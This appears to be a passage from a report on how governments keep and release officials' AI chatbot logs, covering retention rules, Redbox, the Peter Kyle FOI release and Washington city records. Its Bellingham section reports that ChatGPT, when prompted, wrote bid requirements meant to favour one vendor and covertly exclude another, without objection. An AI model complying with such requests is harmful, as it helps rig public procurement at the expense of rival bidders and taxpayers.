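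The oldest method is to copy the important parts by hand into the system where the organisation keeps its other records. The Queensland Government's *Artificial Intelligence and public records* tells public bodies to do a version of this, because generative AI systems are not designed for record-keeping. The University of Washington treats prompts and outputs as drafts, but asks staff who rely on them to create a substantive record to move them to a more secure store. Britain's ICO advises authorities to transfer official AI material to a corporate system with a set retention period.

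Officials can copy a chat by hand into the file on the decision it concerns, where a later reader will look for it. But they can forget to do this, and they tend to copy the last answer without the time, the model or the rejected versions. The official choosing what to copy may also be the person whose judgement the record would expose. Copying by hand works best alongside an automatic log, which lets someone else check what the official left out.

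### Redbox

In April 2025, New Scientist reported that thousands of civil servants were using Redbox, but that government departments said they kept no record of the prompts. *UK Government use of AI* (2025), a note by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, summarises the story and the comments of Jon Baines, one of the firm's data protection specialists. Baines was surprised that the government said it could not retrieve prompts from its own system. He acknowledged that courts have not required public bodies to keep public records before the archiving stage, but he thought it could be very important, as a matter of good practice, to keep prompts that helped to develop policy.

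DSIT's description of Redbox largely explains the departments' answers. The tool stored data in Britain for 30 days, and the data was "not accessible, even to administrators". In February 2025 it had about 2,000 users in DSIT, the Cabinet Office and the prime minister's office, and was gaining about 150 a week. Users could upload documents classified up to Official Sensitive, and that month Redbox processed 7,000 documents, including policies and evaluations of grants. Departments normally keep records of this kind of work.

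Users could probably still reopen their chats during the 30 days, since the system kept a session history. A department that received a request could therefore have asked them to search, but it would have had to act fast. British authorities normally have 20 working days (about four weeks) to reply, so a chat that was three days old when the request arrived could disappear before the reply was due.

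DBT, by contrast, copied every interaction on its own Redbox into a secure internal store. Staff in certain roles, including data scientists, evaluators and senior managers, could see the data if they had permission and a valid reason. About 200 people took part in the trial, and around 50 used the tool each day. DBT kept the complete log as part of evaluating whether the tool was useful, and its description gives no date for deleting the copies.

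The two versions began from the same published code, so it is hard to blame the technology for the missing logs. One department built a store and the other set a short retention limit. The comparison is weaker evidence about other departments, many of which may have had nothing to keep. In *Government Departments*, an answer to a parliamentary question, then DSIT minister Feryal Clark (2025) listed only DSIT, the Prime Minister's Office and the Cabinet Office as having Redbox, apart from DBT, which had its own version. A ministry that had never used the tool could truthfully report that it held no prompts, and that would not be a case of deletion.

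The central government team retired its Redbox code in December 2025, according to *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026). Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* reported on a DSIT letter confirming that the tool had closed along with several other AI pilots. If the 30-day rule still applied at the end, the last conversations were gone within a month of the closure, except for anything users had copied out.

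DBT's version continues as DBT Assist, and its new design makes logging harder in one respect. Users now pick a specialised tool instead of starting with an empty chat. One of these, the Submissions Checker, tests the argument and evidence in papers that officials send to ministers. The tool presumably already has instructions on how to criticise a draft, so the user need only supply one. A log of what the user typed would contain the paper but almost nothing about the standard the model applied. To understand a change an official made on the tool's advice, a later reader would also need the instructions the tool had that day.

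### How long the archives say to keep them

The US National Archives set no single period for AI conversations in their memo of August 2026. They divided the conversations that count as federal records into three groups:

- *Transitory records* are those an agency needs for less than 180 days and does not need for financial or legal obligations. The agency can destroy them as soon as it no longer needs them. The 180 days are not a minimum, so a chat may lawfully last a week.
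- *Intermediary records* are those an agency uses to create a later record. It can destroy them once the later record exists.
- *Everything else* follows the retention schedule for the document that results. A chat behind an email has the email's period, and a chat behind a final report has the report's.

Chats that do not count as federal records need no schedule at all, and agencies may delete them when they like.

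The rule for intermediary records could affect many important conversations. If the ferry aide worked for an American agency, the chat might qualify because the aide used it to write a briefing. The agency could then delete the chat once the briefing was finished. It would keep the briefing for years, but not the chatbot's first answer. Even so, an agency that took seriously its duty to document basic policies and decisions would keep a chat that explained a decision better than the finished paper did.

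The memo also gives an example of prompts worth keeping. An agency may decide that staff who use AI to find documents for a freedom-of-information request must keep their prompts in the case file. If the requester sues, the agency may have to describe its search to a court, and the prompts are evidence of what it looked for.

Britain's National Archives appear not to have set a retention period specifically for AI conversations. Public bodies follow the *Code of Practice on the management of records* (2021), which the culture department, DCMS, issued under the Freedom of Information Act. Under the code, they should keep information for as long as it has value, including value for accountability or history, and preserve the technical details that give it context. Staff may routinely delete trivial material. A body must be able to explain why it no longer holds something, using either a record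 of the destruction or its written policy. Records of historical value must eventually go to the National Archives or another approved archive, as the government guidance *Using AI to manage the digital heap* explains.

In April 2025, the government confirmed that this code applies to AI data. But Clark (2025), in *Public Sector*, added that whether and how long departments keep such information "will vary depending on the technology used". This is hard to reconcile with the code, under which retention should depend on the value of the information. A conversation about ferry subsidies has the same value whether the official's chatbot deletes it after 30 days or never deletes it. Clark may be describing what happens in practice, as the Redbox case suggests.

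The code has limited force. The Information Commissioner can issue a "practice recommendation" to a body that ignores it. The Freedom of Information Act makes it an offence for an authority to destroy records to prevent their disclosure, but this does not cover records that a routine setting deleted before anyone asked for them.

Washington State Archives' *Electronic Records Management* (2024) takes the same position as the American and British archives, that generative AI records have no single retention period. The period depends on a record's content and function. King County applies this to prompts as well as outputs. The principle is reasonable, since nobody would keep all emails for the same length of time, but it means somebody has to read or at least classify each conversation before the archive can know how long to keep it.

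### Keeping everything or keeping a selection

The National Archives of Australia makes the fullest official case for keeping records selectively. Under guidance updated in September 2026, agencies do not need to keep every prompt, output or log. They should keep an output if it contributes substantially to a significant record, is evidence of a sensitive activity, or if someone relies on it for a recommendation or decision. The more important the result, the stronger the reason to keep the prompts and sources behind it. Agencies can usually destroy unused research and minor drafts once they no longer need them.

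The Australian archives warn that "over-retention" raises storage costs, makes the authoritative documents harder to find, leaves sensitive information exposed for longer and slows answers to freedom-of-information requests. The British code lists both "inappropriate hoarding" and the loss of information as risks. European-style data protection law also requires a body to delete personal data when it no longer needs it, with exceptions for archives and historical research.

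Keeping every conversation has real drawbacks. At the rate of February 2025, Redbox alone would have processed 84,000 documents a year, any of which could contain somebody's name or a negotiating position. A huge log can even make public access worse. In Britain an authority may refuse an information request if answering it would cost too much, and a request for every chat in a department could easily reach that limit. The ICO expects the authority to help the requester narrow the request. That is practical only if the log reliably records the time and user account of each conversation, so that a journalist can ask for one office's conversations about ferries in the first week of March.

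The main argument for keeping everything is that the official who would otherwise select what to keep is an interested party, and may have to choose months before anyone knows that a decision was controversial. At 21:16 the aide in the example had no reason to file an answer he or she had just rejected. Under the Australian test, that answer might well count as unused material because it contributed nothing to the final briefing. Yet a reader would learn more from it about how the aide reached the recommendation than from the answer in the briefing.

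Keeping only part of a conversation can also distort it, because the extract lacks the turns that explain it. If a conversation is important enough to keep in part, it is safer to keep all of it and mark the passages that mattered. The Australian archives, however, consider keeping a whole chat over-retention when an agency needs only certain prompts or outputs.

Much of the disagreement disappears if conversations are logged automatically for a limited time and staff later choose what to keep from the log. The Australian guidance already tells agencies to keep logs long enough for staff to copy out what the official record needs. The main question is then how long that should be. Thirty days is enough for a routine letter, but a policy can take a year to reach a minister. If the log were kept until the decision was final and the time for challenging it had passed, staff would have some idea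 of what had mattered when they made their selection. Someone other than the official whose conversations it records would also need to hold the log.

Such compromises would not satisfy a researcher looking for value drift, who needs years of apparently harmless conversations. An archive could meet that need by keeping the full logs of a few senior posts and letting the rest expire. But it would then hold a concentration of sensitive material in one place, and the chatbot company might have copies too.

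Whatever retention period a body chooses, it must be able to stop deletion. The Australian archives tell agencies to make sure they can suspend automatic disposal when a request, lawsuit or inquiry begins. Officials can defeat this by using a temporary chat, which leaves the employer nothing to preserve. Under the British code, only people the authority has authorised may decide to destroy its information. An official who switches to temporary mode for government work makes that decision alone, before anyone can know whether the conversation will be worth keeping. A department could permit temporary chats for dictionary queries and forbid them for policy work, or buy a service that lets it disable the mode.

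## Requests for ministers' chat logs

In early 2025, the journalist Chris Stokel-Walker could request the ChatGPT conversations of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, because ChatGPT had kept them in Kyle's account history. Stokel-Walker had read a PoliticsHome interview in which Kyle said he often talked to ChatGPT. In New Scientist, Stokel-Walker recalls wondering whether officials would treat the chats like emails, which requesters often obtain, or like search queries, which past practice suggested they could not obtain.

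### The Peter Kyle request

On 14 January 2025, the requester asked for Kyle's whole ChatGPT history in OpenAI's export format. The requester cited the interview and argued that it did not matter whether Kyle owned the account, because he had spoken publicly about using ChatGPT in his job.

DSIT largely accepted this. Its reply, *Export of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025), treated Kyle as holding his official chats on the department's behalf, and his private ones as outside the Act. But DSIT refused the request on cost grounds. It estimated that staff would need more than the legal limit of 24 hours to convert the export's technical file into something readable and separate the official material from the private.

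DSIT also told the requester that a request for "a plain text copy of prompts and responses" that Kyle made in his capacity as secretary of state would succeed. Staff could copy this from the readable page in the export. DSIT received a request in almost exactly those words the same day, 11 February, and released the chats on 11 March.

The mixture of private and official chats was therefore not enough on its own to block a request, since staff had to separate them for the narrower request too. The narrower wording mainly saved staff from dealing with the technical file and its metadata. DSIT released seven questions and their answers, without dates or the model's name.

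In one conversation, Kyle gave his job title and asked which podcasts he should appear on to reach a wide audience. The output suggested *The Infinite Monkey Cage*, *The Naked Scientists* and two others. When he asked which had the most listeners, the output included a caveat that specific figures were not public, but listed over 140 million downloads for *The Naked Scientists*. It recommended both programmes without choosing between them.

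Kyle also asked why small and medium-sized British businesses were so slow to adopt AI. ChatGPT returned ten reasons, including cost, a shortage of skills, doubts about return on investment and a lack of government support. It suggested government grants, training programmes and awareness campaigns, and cited no sources. In the other four questions, Kyle asked twice what digital inclusion was, once for an explanation of antimatter for someone without a scientific background, and once for a succinct way to explain "quantum".

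Only the question about small businesses comes close to policy advice. It is undated, so nobody can tell whether Kyle asked it before or after a decision on the subject, or while preparing for an interview. The release also does not show whether Kyle had deleted any exchanges or how many DSIT classed as private, though Stokel-Walker says many were.

He describes the release as a world first and a legal precedent. Tim Turner, a data protection expert in Manchester, told him, "I'm surprised that you got them." But the legal precedent is weak, because DSIT chose to release the chats and no tribunal ordered it to. The ICO's 2026 guidance on prompts and outputs gives requesters firmer support.

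### The cost limit and "vexatious" requests

A British government department may refuse a request for a minister's chat logs if answering it would cost more than £600. The regulations set the rate for staff time at £25 an hour, whatever the person earns, so the limit is 24 hours of work. If staff take a minute to decide whether an exchange is official, they can sort 1,440 exchanges in that time, or about seven months of use by a minister who has ten exchanges every working day. If they take three minutes, they can sort 480 exchanges, or about ten weeks of use. The limit for local councils and most other public bodies is £450, or 18 hours.

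Staff may count only the time spent on four tasks towards the limit: establishing whether the authority holds the information, finding it, retrieving it and extracting it from a larger document. DSIT treated separating Kyle's official chats from his private ones as extraction. Staff may not count time spent deciding whether an exemption applies or blacking out exempt passages, even if that takes weeks.

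DSIT did not publish the number of chats in Kyle's export or the time it expected each step to take. Its estimate seems high in one respect, because the technical file is in JSON, a common text format, and a programmer could write a short script to print every prompt in it with its date. Reading the prompts to see which were official would take longer, but DSIT did this within the limit for the narrower request.

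Authorities use section 14 of the Act, which lets them refuse a "vexatious" request, for burdens that the cost limit leaves out. In 2012 a tribunal ruled, in a case about the Independent Police Complaints Commission, that a request can be vexatious purely because it would cause a "grossly oppressive" amount of work, even if the requester is acting in good faith. In 2018 the Upper Tribunal added, in a case involving the Cabinet Office, that a clear public interest in the information does not rule out such a refusal, though the authority has to weigh that interest against the work.

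Under the ICO's guidance, an authority is likely to have a good case for refusing on this ground when the requester has asked for a substantial volume of information, the authority has real concerns about exempt material, which it could substantiate, and that material is so scattered that staff cannot easily isolate it. Long chat logs can easily meet the last condition, because any prompt might contain a name or a negotiating position. A release the size of Kyle's would be too small to meet the first.

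### Later requests to Kyle's department

New Scientist's story, published in March 2025, prompted a wave of similar requests. DSIT published its replies to six of them on 10 April.

| What the requester wanted | DSIT's reply |
|---|---|
| Official ChatGPT prompts and responses of all DSIT ministers since 5 July 2024 | Kyle's were already public, and the other ministers had not used ChatGPT officially |
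| Official prompts and answers of four named DSIT ministers, from ChatGPT and other generative AI systems | Held, but refused as vexatious |
| Ministers' ChatGPT conversations through government email accounts, 1 December 2024 to 17 March 2025 | None held |
| DSIT staff's conversations with any chatbot, with related policies and emails | Refused |
| Conversations of any British minister with any chatbot, with related policies and emails | Refused on cost |
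| DSIT's emails and Teams messages about New Scientist's story | Held, but refused as vexatious |

The request about all British ministers was so broad that DSIT said just checking whether it held anything would exceed the limit. In *Records of interactions with ChatGPT* (2025), it advised the requester to specify the chatbots, a minister and a date range. The request for staff records, refused in *FOI2025-00257* (2025), was also too broad because it covered everyone in the department.

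*ChatGPT history of ministers using government emails* (2025) shows how a narrow request can miss relevant records. DSIT had just released Kyle's official chats, but replied that it held none matching this request. Either Kyle had signed up with a private address, or all his official chats took place before December 2024.

The two replies at the top of the table are hard to reconcile. In *ChatGPT history of ministers in DSIT* (2025), the department said no minister other than Kyle had used ChatGPT in an official capacity. In *ChatGPT history for ministers in DSIT* (2025), it said it held the requested prompts and answers for Feryal Clark, Lord Vallance, Chris Bryant and Baroness Jones, and that there was a "substantial volume" of material.

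Both could be true if the four ministers had used other tools. The reply that reported no use concerned only ChatGPT, while the request refused as vexatious included "other generative AI systems". DSIT had Redbox at the time, but its 30-day limit makes it an unlikely source of a large collection. The four would also have had to use these other tools far more than Kyle used ChatGPT for official work.

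A likelier explanation is that someone at DSIT reused a letter. The refusal concerning the four ministers is almost word for word the same as *Emails and messages relating to a media query* (2025), DSIT's refusal of New Scientist's request for emails about its story. In both letters, DSIT says its searches found information unrelated to Kyle's ChatGPT history, which makes sense in a reply about emails on the Kyle story but not in one about four other ministers' chats. DSIT also suggests in both letters narrowing "the first component" of the request to an email with a specific subject line. New Scientist's request had several components, but the request about the four ministers had only one and did not mention email.

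If DSIT copied the reasons, it may also have copied the statement that it held the information. The letters cannot prove this, and the searches may instead have found emails that mentioned chatbots. Stokel-Walker accepts the reply that Clark, then the minister for AI, had not used ChatGPT officially. The requester could have asked DSIT to review its refusal and to state which tool each of the four had used. That would probably have resolved the contradiction without DSIT releasing any prompts.

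### Ministers who report no official use

Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, took up their posts in September 2025. In response to a request of 23 April 2026, the government said that neither had used ChatGPT or another AI chatbot for ministerial business since then, according to Tech.eu's *AI minister shuns ChatGPT for ministerial business* (2026). Both use AI privately. Kendall told the BBC that she used it "personally rather than at work", and the Telegraph had reported that Narayan used ChatGPT for "core research" and background information.

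Private and official use are hard to separate here. If a minister for AI researches a subject in the evening and speaks about it in parliament the next day, the research arguably concerns public business, even if the minister calls it private. The government said that the two ministers "do not personally use chatbots" for ministerial business but that AI tools support the work they direct. That description would cover an aide's chats on a minister's behalf.

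In the ICO's *Cabinet Office* (2026), a requester asked for information the prime minister held about the "dangerous right wing politics" of Nigel Farage or his party, Reform UK. The Commissioner decided that the Cabinet Office would not hold any such information for the purposes of the Act. By the same reasoning, a minister's chat about party business, such as how to attack an opponent at an election, would probably fall outside the Act, even if the minister typed it on a government laptop.

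The Scottish Government has answered several requests about ministers and chatbots under Scotland's own freedom-of-information law. In April 2025 it said that it logged attempts to reach AI websites, but not what anyone typed into them or what came back (Scottish Government, *Scottish Government policy guidance on Artificial Intelligence use*, 2025). Another requester, who had asked for ministers' ChatGPT queries since the start of 2024, then asked how often ministers had visited the site. The Scottish Government's *Scottish Ministers usage of ChatGPT* (2025) reports zero logged visits from government-managed devices.

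The government keeps the access logs behind that figure for six months, so in April 2025 they would have reached back only to about October 2024, leaving out most of the first year the requester had asked about. The logs also don't cover private phones and computers.

In July 2025 the Scottish Government went further, telling a requester who had asked about all large language models that ministers "have confirmed they do not use LLMs (AI tools) for Government business" (Scottish Government, *Scottish Government Ministers interactions with Large Language Models*, 2025). It gave the same answer for their special advisers in *Special Advisers and ChatGPT documentation* (2025). These replies cover private devices and other chatbots, which the access logs could not, but they rely on the ministers' and advisers' own accounts. A requester has no practical way to check those accounts, though they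 may well be accurate. Ministers also decide for themselves what counts as government business.

In the rest of Britain, a requester who doubts an authority's reply that it holds no information can complain to the ICO, which decides whether the authority more likely than not holds it. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2025), the ICO accepted on that basis that the Home Office held none of the information a requester had sought about the use of ChatGPT.

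### Rulings on refusals

No tribunal appears to have ruled on a request for a British minister's chat log. The closest decision concerns the tax authority, HMRC. In December 2023 Thomas Elsbury, a specialist in claims for research and development tax relief, asked about the use of language models by the HMRC team that checks such claims. HMRC confirmed that it held relevant information but withheld it, arguing that disclosure would prejudice tax collection. After Elsbury complained to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), HMRC changed its position and said it should have refused to confirm or deny that it held anything. The Commissioner sided with HMRC in the ICO's decision, *HM Revenue and Customs* (2024).

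Elsbury appealed, representing himself, and the First-tier Tribunal allowed the appeal on 2 August 2025 in *Thomas Elsbury v The Information Commissioner* (2025). According to SCL's *First Tier Tribunal considers FOI request regarding use of generative AI tools* (2025), the tribunal found that HMRC could not take back its clear confirmation that it held the information. It also found that HMRC had produced no evidence that merely confirming or denying the use of language models would increase fraud.

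The tribunal added that it would have ruled for Elsbury on the public interest anyway. It gave considerable weight to his arguments that using generative AI in taxation raises serious questions of fairness and transparency, and that HMRC's secrecy was discouraging genuine claims. Puzzling letters with American spellings and inconsistent reasoning had damaged taxpayers' trust in HMRC.

Elsbury won, and the tribunal gave HMRC 35 working days to confirm whether it held the material and then either release it or rely on a different exemption. First-tier rulings do not bind later tribunals, and this one concerned a team's use of AI, not anyone's prompts. Still, it would help a requester challenge a department that admits to holding a minister's chats and later refuses to say whether they exist. DSIT would have been open to such a challenge if it had tried to withdraw its statement about the four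 ministers.

In 2026 the Commissioner also pressed authorities to prove the burdens they claimed. The culture department had refused as vexatious seven requests that one person sent on the same day. In the ICO's *Department for Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS)* (2026), the Commissioner ruled that the department had not shown a grossly oppressive burden, because it had neither quantified the work nor supported its claims with meaningful evidence. DSIT's published refusals of April 2025 contain no figures for the work either, so they might have failed the same test.

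*Under the microscope* (Wyeth, 2026) reports that the Commissioner also told public authorities they need solid evidence to refuse a request under the cost limit, even when they claim that just finding out whether they hold the information would cost too much. The Commissioner said this in a case about the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) and legal reviews of a welfare benefit. DSIT had used the same kind of refusal for the request about all British ministers.

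A requester can prove that a department holds information and still be refused it on cost grounds. In a 2026 appeal about the algorithm that DWP used to decide when to move people onto Universal Credit, the tribunal found that the department held more information than the ICO had accepted, but that supplying it would exceed the cost limit (Solicitors Journal, *Lotz v Information Commissioner*). *AI and FOI Requests*, a commentary by the law firm Wiggin, mentions reports that the government is considering a lower limit. If the government halved it to £300, staff who needed a minute per exchange could sort only 720 exchanges before reaching it.

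### Requests outside Britain

Researchers in Canada and Australia asked Stokel-Walker how to word requests to their own ministers. He writes that many of the requests that followed his story failed, as governments relied more on legal exceptions. No chat log from a minister outside Britain appears to have become public.

In New Zealand, another requester asked the prime minister's department for the prompts and full chat histories behind AI-generated caricatures of opposition politicians that the governing National Party had posted. The department refused in March 2026 because it did not hold the information and the party is not subject to the country's Official Information Act (Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, *Official Information Act request relating to the use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The Parliamentary Service, which provides members of parliament with Microsoft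 Copilot, is not subject to the Act either. A politician who is both a minister and a party member may therefore have some chats that the Act covers and others that it does not.

The largest comparable release came from an Australian official. Hamish Hansford, head of national security at the Department of Home Affairs, mentioned in a speech in August 2025 that he had been trying Copilot. The news site Crikey requested his logs and received 50 documents covering two months, according to its story, which Startup Daily republished as *Australia's national security boss used Microsoft's Copilot to write counter-terrorism speeches* (2025).

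These logs were more useful than Kyle's because they included times. At 11.50 on the morning of the speech, Hansford asked for an analysis of Australia's critical infrastructure since 1980. Copilot produced nearly 900 words, and parts of his speech that evening followed them closely. He had also asked for examples of threats, and several from the revised text appeared in the speech. But the logs lacked Copilot's reply to his request for an analogy, so nobody could tell whether the "spider's web" he mentioned on stage came from the chatbot.

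The department withheld another 12 documents as personal interactions between Hansford and members of his team. It also blacked out other passages, including the audience for another speech. Hansford signed the decision letter. He may have applied the law correctly, but he was deciding how much to release from logs that would expose his own judgement.

The Australian Department of Health lists a 2026 request for all AI chat logs of its most senior official, Blair Comley, between 1 February and 23 April, but its entry gives no outcome. In response to another request, the Australian Department of Finance released receipts for a ChatGPT subscription billed to the senator Sarah Henderson, at 22 dollars a month including tax. Such receipts show that an account existed and in which months, but not what a politician asked. This makes it easier to target a later request for chats.

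### How to word a request

The successful requests named one person who had already spoken publicly about using a particular chatbot. That admission may have mattered as much as the requests' wording. Someone sent Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) a close copy of the Kyle request, asking for the national statistician Sir Ian Diamond's prompts to Copilot, ChatGPT and Claude. The ONS replied that it held nothing because he did not use those chatbots.

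Wording still decides whether an authority can search at reasonable cost. A British request might read:

> Please send me a plain text copy of all prompts that the Secretary of State for Transport entered into ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot or the department's own chatbot in an official capacity between 1 and 31 March 2026, using any account or device, together with the responses. Please include the date and time of each prompt and the name of the model, unless this would take the request over the cost limit.

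A request can ask for plain text, which DSIT said it could supply for Kyle. The phrase "in an official capacity" excludes private chats, which the requester could not obtain anyway. The request can also ask for the dates and model name, which the Kyle release lacked, but it should make them optional in case the department again says that the technical file costs too much to process. Limiting the request to one minister and one month keeps the number of exchanges small.

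Listing the tools avoids both problems that arose at DSIT. A department can truthfully answer a request for ChatGPT logs alone by saying it holds nothing, even if the minister uses Copilot every day, and a request covering any AI system gives it a reason to refuse on cost. The wording "any account or device" avoids the result received by the requester who specified government email accounts.

Staff guidance, press lines and emails about the chats belong in a separate request, because they make the request larger and may be exempt. The chats of the minister's aides also belong in a separate request, which is worth making if the minister reports no personal use. Splitting a large request into several small ones on the same subject will not avoid the cost limit, because a British authority may add together the costs of similar requests that one person makes within 60 working days.

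It helps to send the request soon after the minister mentions the chatbot, before the conversations are deleted under a short retention period. Requesters who use a chatbot to draft the request should check the draft, because the ICO finds that AI-written requests can need clarification, which delays the answer.

If the authority refuses because of cost, the requester can ask how many exchanges it found and how long it took to sort a sample, and can ask for help narrowing the request. In the ICO's *Department for Business & Trade (DBT)* (2026), the Commissioner found that the department had failed in its duty to advise and assist someone who wanted WhatsApp messages, even though it held none. If the authority says the minister does not use chatbots, the requester can ask whether staff searched an account, checked device logs or simply asked the minister.

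## Chat logs of American city and state employees

Peter Kyle's department refused a request for all its staff's chatbot conversations, saying it was too broad. Several public bodies in Washington State have answered equally broad requests, releasing far more than Kyle's seven questions, mostly from unelected staff.

One of the earliest requests for chat logs went to the Seattle Police Department in late April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's launch. Terse (2023), in *ChatGPT chat history*, asked for every ChatGPT session that its employees had held on city-owned devices since 1 March. The department had a backlog of more than 2,000 requests, but it released a first batch of chats on 15 June and the rest on 3 August, charging $1.25 per batch. It described the first batch as the chats it had collected from employees so far, which suggests that it relied on them to hand over their own. The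 request did not cover personal phones.

### The Washington investigation

For an investigation published in August 2025, two public broadcasters in the Seattle area, Cascade PBS and KNKX, asked nearly a dozen Washington cities for two years of ChatGPT logs and received thousands of pages. *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (Sanford, 2025) focused on Everett and Bellingham because they had replied fastest and most fully. Other cities, including Seattle, were still sending their logs in instalments.

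Sanford did not regard the two cities as outliers. How fast a city replies probably depends more on its size and its records office than on how its staff use chatbots, but reply speed and chatbot use may be linked. The mayors of Everett and Bellingham both encourage staff to use AI, so employees there had less reason to hide their chats. Seattle does not authorise its employees to use ChatGPT, so an employee there who hands over a log may be admitting to breaking a rule. Logs that KNKX later obtained from the city show that some employees had tried ChatGPT anyway, mainly to draft emails, presentations and grant applications (Sanford, 2026, *Seattle mayor pumps the brakes on the city's AI chatbot adoption*).

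In Everett and Bellingham, too, employees seem to have supplied their own logs, so they could have deleted some chats first. Some of the conversations end with the user asking ChatGPT how to export a chat history, probably after hearing about the request.

Logs came from nearly every department in both cities, but none came from an elected official. Bellingham's mayor, Kim Lund, said she had used ChatGPT and Claude in her job without logging in, so her chats weren't saved. She defended this by calling the work "transitory", and said she now makes sure to log in.

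The investigation is therefore good evidence that a practice exists, since one log can establish that, but poor evidence of how common it is. Readers can't use it to calculate what share of employees ask ChatGPT for policy advice, or whether Everett's employees do so more often than Seattle's. Page counts don't help much, because a single pasted document can fill dozens of pages.

### From computer code to mayoral letters

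Most of the logs are mundane. Staff used ChatGPT to debug code, format spreadsheets, summarise meeting notes and soften the tone of emails. A firefighter asked for hypothetical medical emergencies to use in training recruits. Other tasks came closer to policy, such as summarising court cases, writing scoring sheets for contracts and updating the cities' comprehensive plans, which guide future development. One Everett employee uploaded a draft ordinance on tenant protections and asked what policy questions the city should consider. Another asked for the best site for a light-rail station and got three suggestions. Sanford (2025) points out in *As Washington state government officials embrace AI, policies are still catching up* that it is not always clear whether staff relied on such advice or were only trying out the tool.

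The logs contain many errors by the chatbot. It made up passenger figures for Bellingham's airport and cited a nonexistent state law in a draft policy for the Everett police. When an Everett employee asked it to find themes in public comments on the city's plan, it grouped 29 of them and described them as concerns about rapid development. The employee read the comments and found that they broadly supported more housing.

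Staff corrected most of the errors Sanford found, which suggests that they check the outputs. However, caught errors are much easier to find in a log than missed ones, because the employee's complaint appears in the next prompt. To find a missed error, a reporter has to check the output against the facts. Sanford looked at Everett's published plan, which includes large paragraphs of ChatGPT's text, and it did not appear to contain any factual mistakes.

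Sanford also compared some of the logs with the documents that the cities eventually used. The amount of ChatGPT's text that survived varied widely.

| Document | What staff asked for | What happened to the output |
|---|---|---|
| Lund's letter supporting a grant for the Lummi Nation | A letter based on the state's call for applications, with facts about violence in Native communities | About half of the final sentences matched it fully or partly |
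| Letter from Everett's mayor, Cassie Franklin, to a member of Congress about a drone bill | A letter, in a three-sentence prompt | It became the whole letter |
| Bellingham's reply to a complaint about unploughed streets | A reply acknowledging the concerns but saying that crews had been out | Staff added four words |
| Letters supporting Everett's application for $7 million in federal housing money | More than 20 individual letters for local leaders and organisations to sign | Almost all of the 23 letters submitted were identical to it |
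| Bellingham's draft AI policy | An example of a city AI policy, and answers to many questions over more than a year | Seven of the ten guiding principles appear partly copied |
| Franklin's speech at a meeting of Sound Transit, the regional transit agency | A speech | Her actual speech was only vaguely similar |

In 2024 the Lummi Nation, a Native American tribe whose land is close to Bellingham, applied for a state grant to hire a coordinator for victims of crime. Lund sent the Washington Department of Commerce a letter of support. Her assistant had given ChatGPT the department's call for applications and asked it to write the letter and include some facts about violence in Native communities.

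ChatGPT wrote a sentence praising the nation's "strong history of community leadership". A reader at the Department of Commerce would probably assume that the neighbouring mayor had seen this leadership for herself. According to Sanford, the assistant gave ChatGPT the state's form and asked for general facts, but did not describe the city's own dealings with the Lummi. The praise may well be deserved, but nothing in the log suggests that it came from anyone's experience.

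Lund said she reads such drafts from top to bottom and changes a word or two, so that the result is always in her voice. Mayors signed letters written by their assistants long before chatbots existed, and the request for a letter of support already assumed that Lund backed the application. Matching text is good evidence of where a sentence came from, but much weaker evidence that the chatbot changed what the mayor wanted to say. The Lummi Nation did not receive the grant, and Sanford does not suggest that the letter was the reason.

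A funder who receives the 23 housing letters is likely to treat them as separate opinions, but the log shows that one employee produced nearly all of them with a chatbot. Applicants have often sent their supporters a template, but identical letters are easier to recognise than ones a chatbot has made to look individual.

### The Bellingham software contract

In January 2026 the same logs led to a more serious story. KNKX's *Bellingham staffer asked ChatGPT to 'exclude' vendor from city contract* (2026) reports that an employee managing the purchase of new utility billing software asked ChatGPT to help one company beat another. KNKX did not name the employee, who had not been found responsible for any wrongdoing.

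City staff preferred VertexOne before the employee prompted ChatGPT. Early in 2025, they watched demonstrations by five software companies and narrowed the choice to VertexOne and Origin SmartCity. After a second round of demonstrations in late February, the employee told a colleague by email that everyone strongly preferred VertexOne's technology. State law generally requires a city to invite competing bids, which the employee wanted to avoid. A draft email to the purchasing manager said that inviting bids would only mean "jumping through hoops". The employee asked ChatGPT to make that line "a little more respectful of the process". The purchasing manager insisted on following the standard procedure.

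On 13 March the employee began using ChatGPT to draft the invitation, and then a list of requirements for bidders. The employee asked for requirements that would "favor VertexOne over Origin Smart City". ChatGPT produced five, and two of them appear word for word in the final list. The employee also asked it to tailor a requirement "to exclude origin smart city without explicitly saying so". The resulting requirement, which went into the list unchanged, barred software that relied on another company's platform. Part of Origin's software did, according to an earlier ChatGPT output. ChatGPT's outputs contained no challenge to the purpose of the prompts.

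Thirteen companies applied. A selection committee, which included the employee, gave VertexOne 275 points and second-place Origin 190. VertexOne bid about $2.5 million for five years and Origin bid $1.45 million. Lund approved the contract on 17 June.

The log is better evidence of the employee's intention than of the chatbot's effect. At least 16 of the 350 requirements matched ChatGPT's text, and Sanford connects only some of those to prompts about the two companies. The committee still scored Origin despite the requirement meant to exclude it, although that requirement may have lowered its score. Every member gave VertexOne full marks in every category except price. Given the strong preference staff had already expressed in February, VertexOne might have won under neutral rules too.

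The prompt is unusually direct evidence of intent. Andrew Hamilton, a lawyer who specialises in procurement fraud, told Sanford that people usually write biased requirements in technical language that outsiders struggle to recognise, and that such cases tend to come to light through a whistleblower. In Bellingham's final list, the requirement looked like an ordinary clause about third-party platforms, but the prompt shows what it was for. An employee who wrote the same clause without a chatbot would probably have left no record of its purpose.

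Even so, the prompt does not show the employee's motive, and nothing in the records suggests a financial interest in any of the companies. The draft email suggests that the employee thought the city had already found the best product and regarded the bidding as a formality. Writing the rules for one bidder would still be unlawful, but it would be a very different offence from taking a bribe. Lund said there was "more context than what's available at face value".

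The city brought in an independent investigator after the reporters asked for comment in December 2025. It expected the investigation to finish in early 2026, but no outcome appears to be public. For now, the log gives strong reason to suspect that an employee tried to rig the bidding, though it does not show whether the attempt changed the result.

### Labels on AI-written documents

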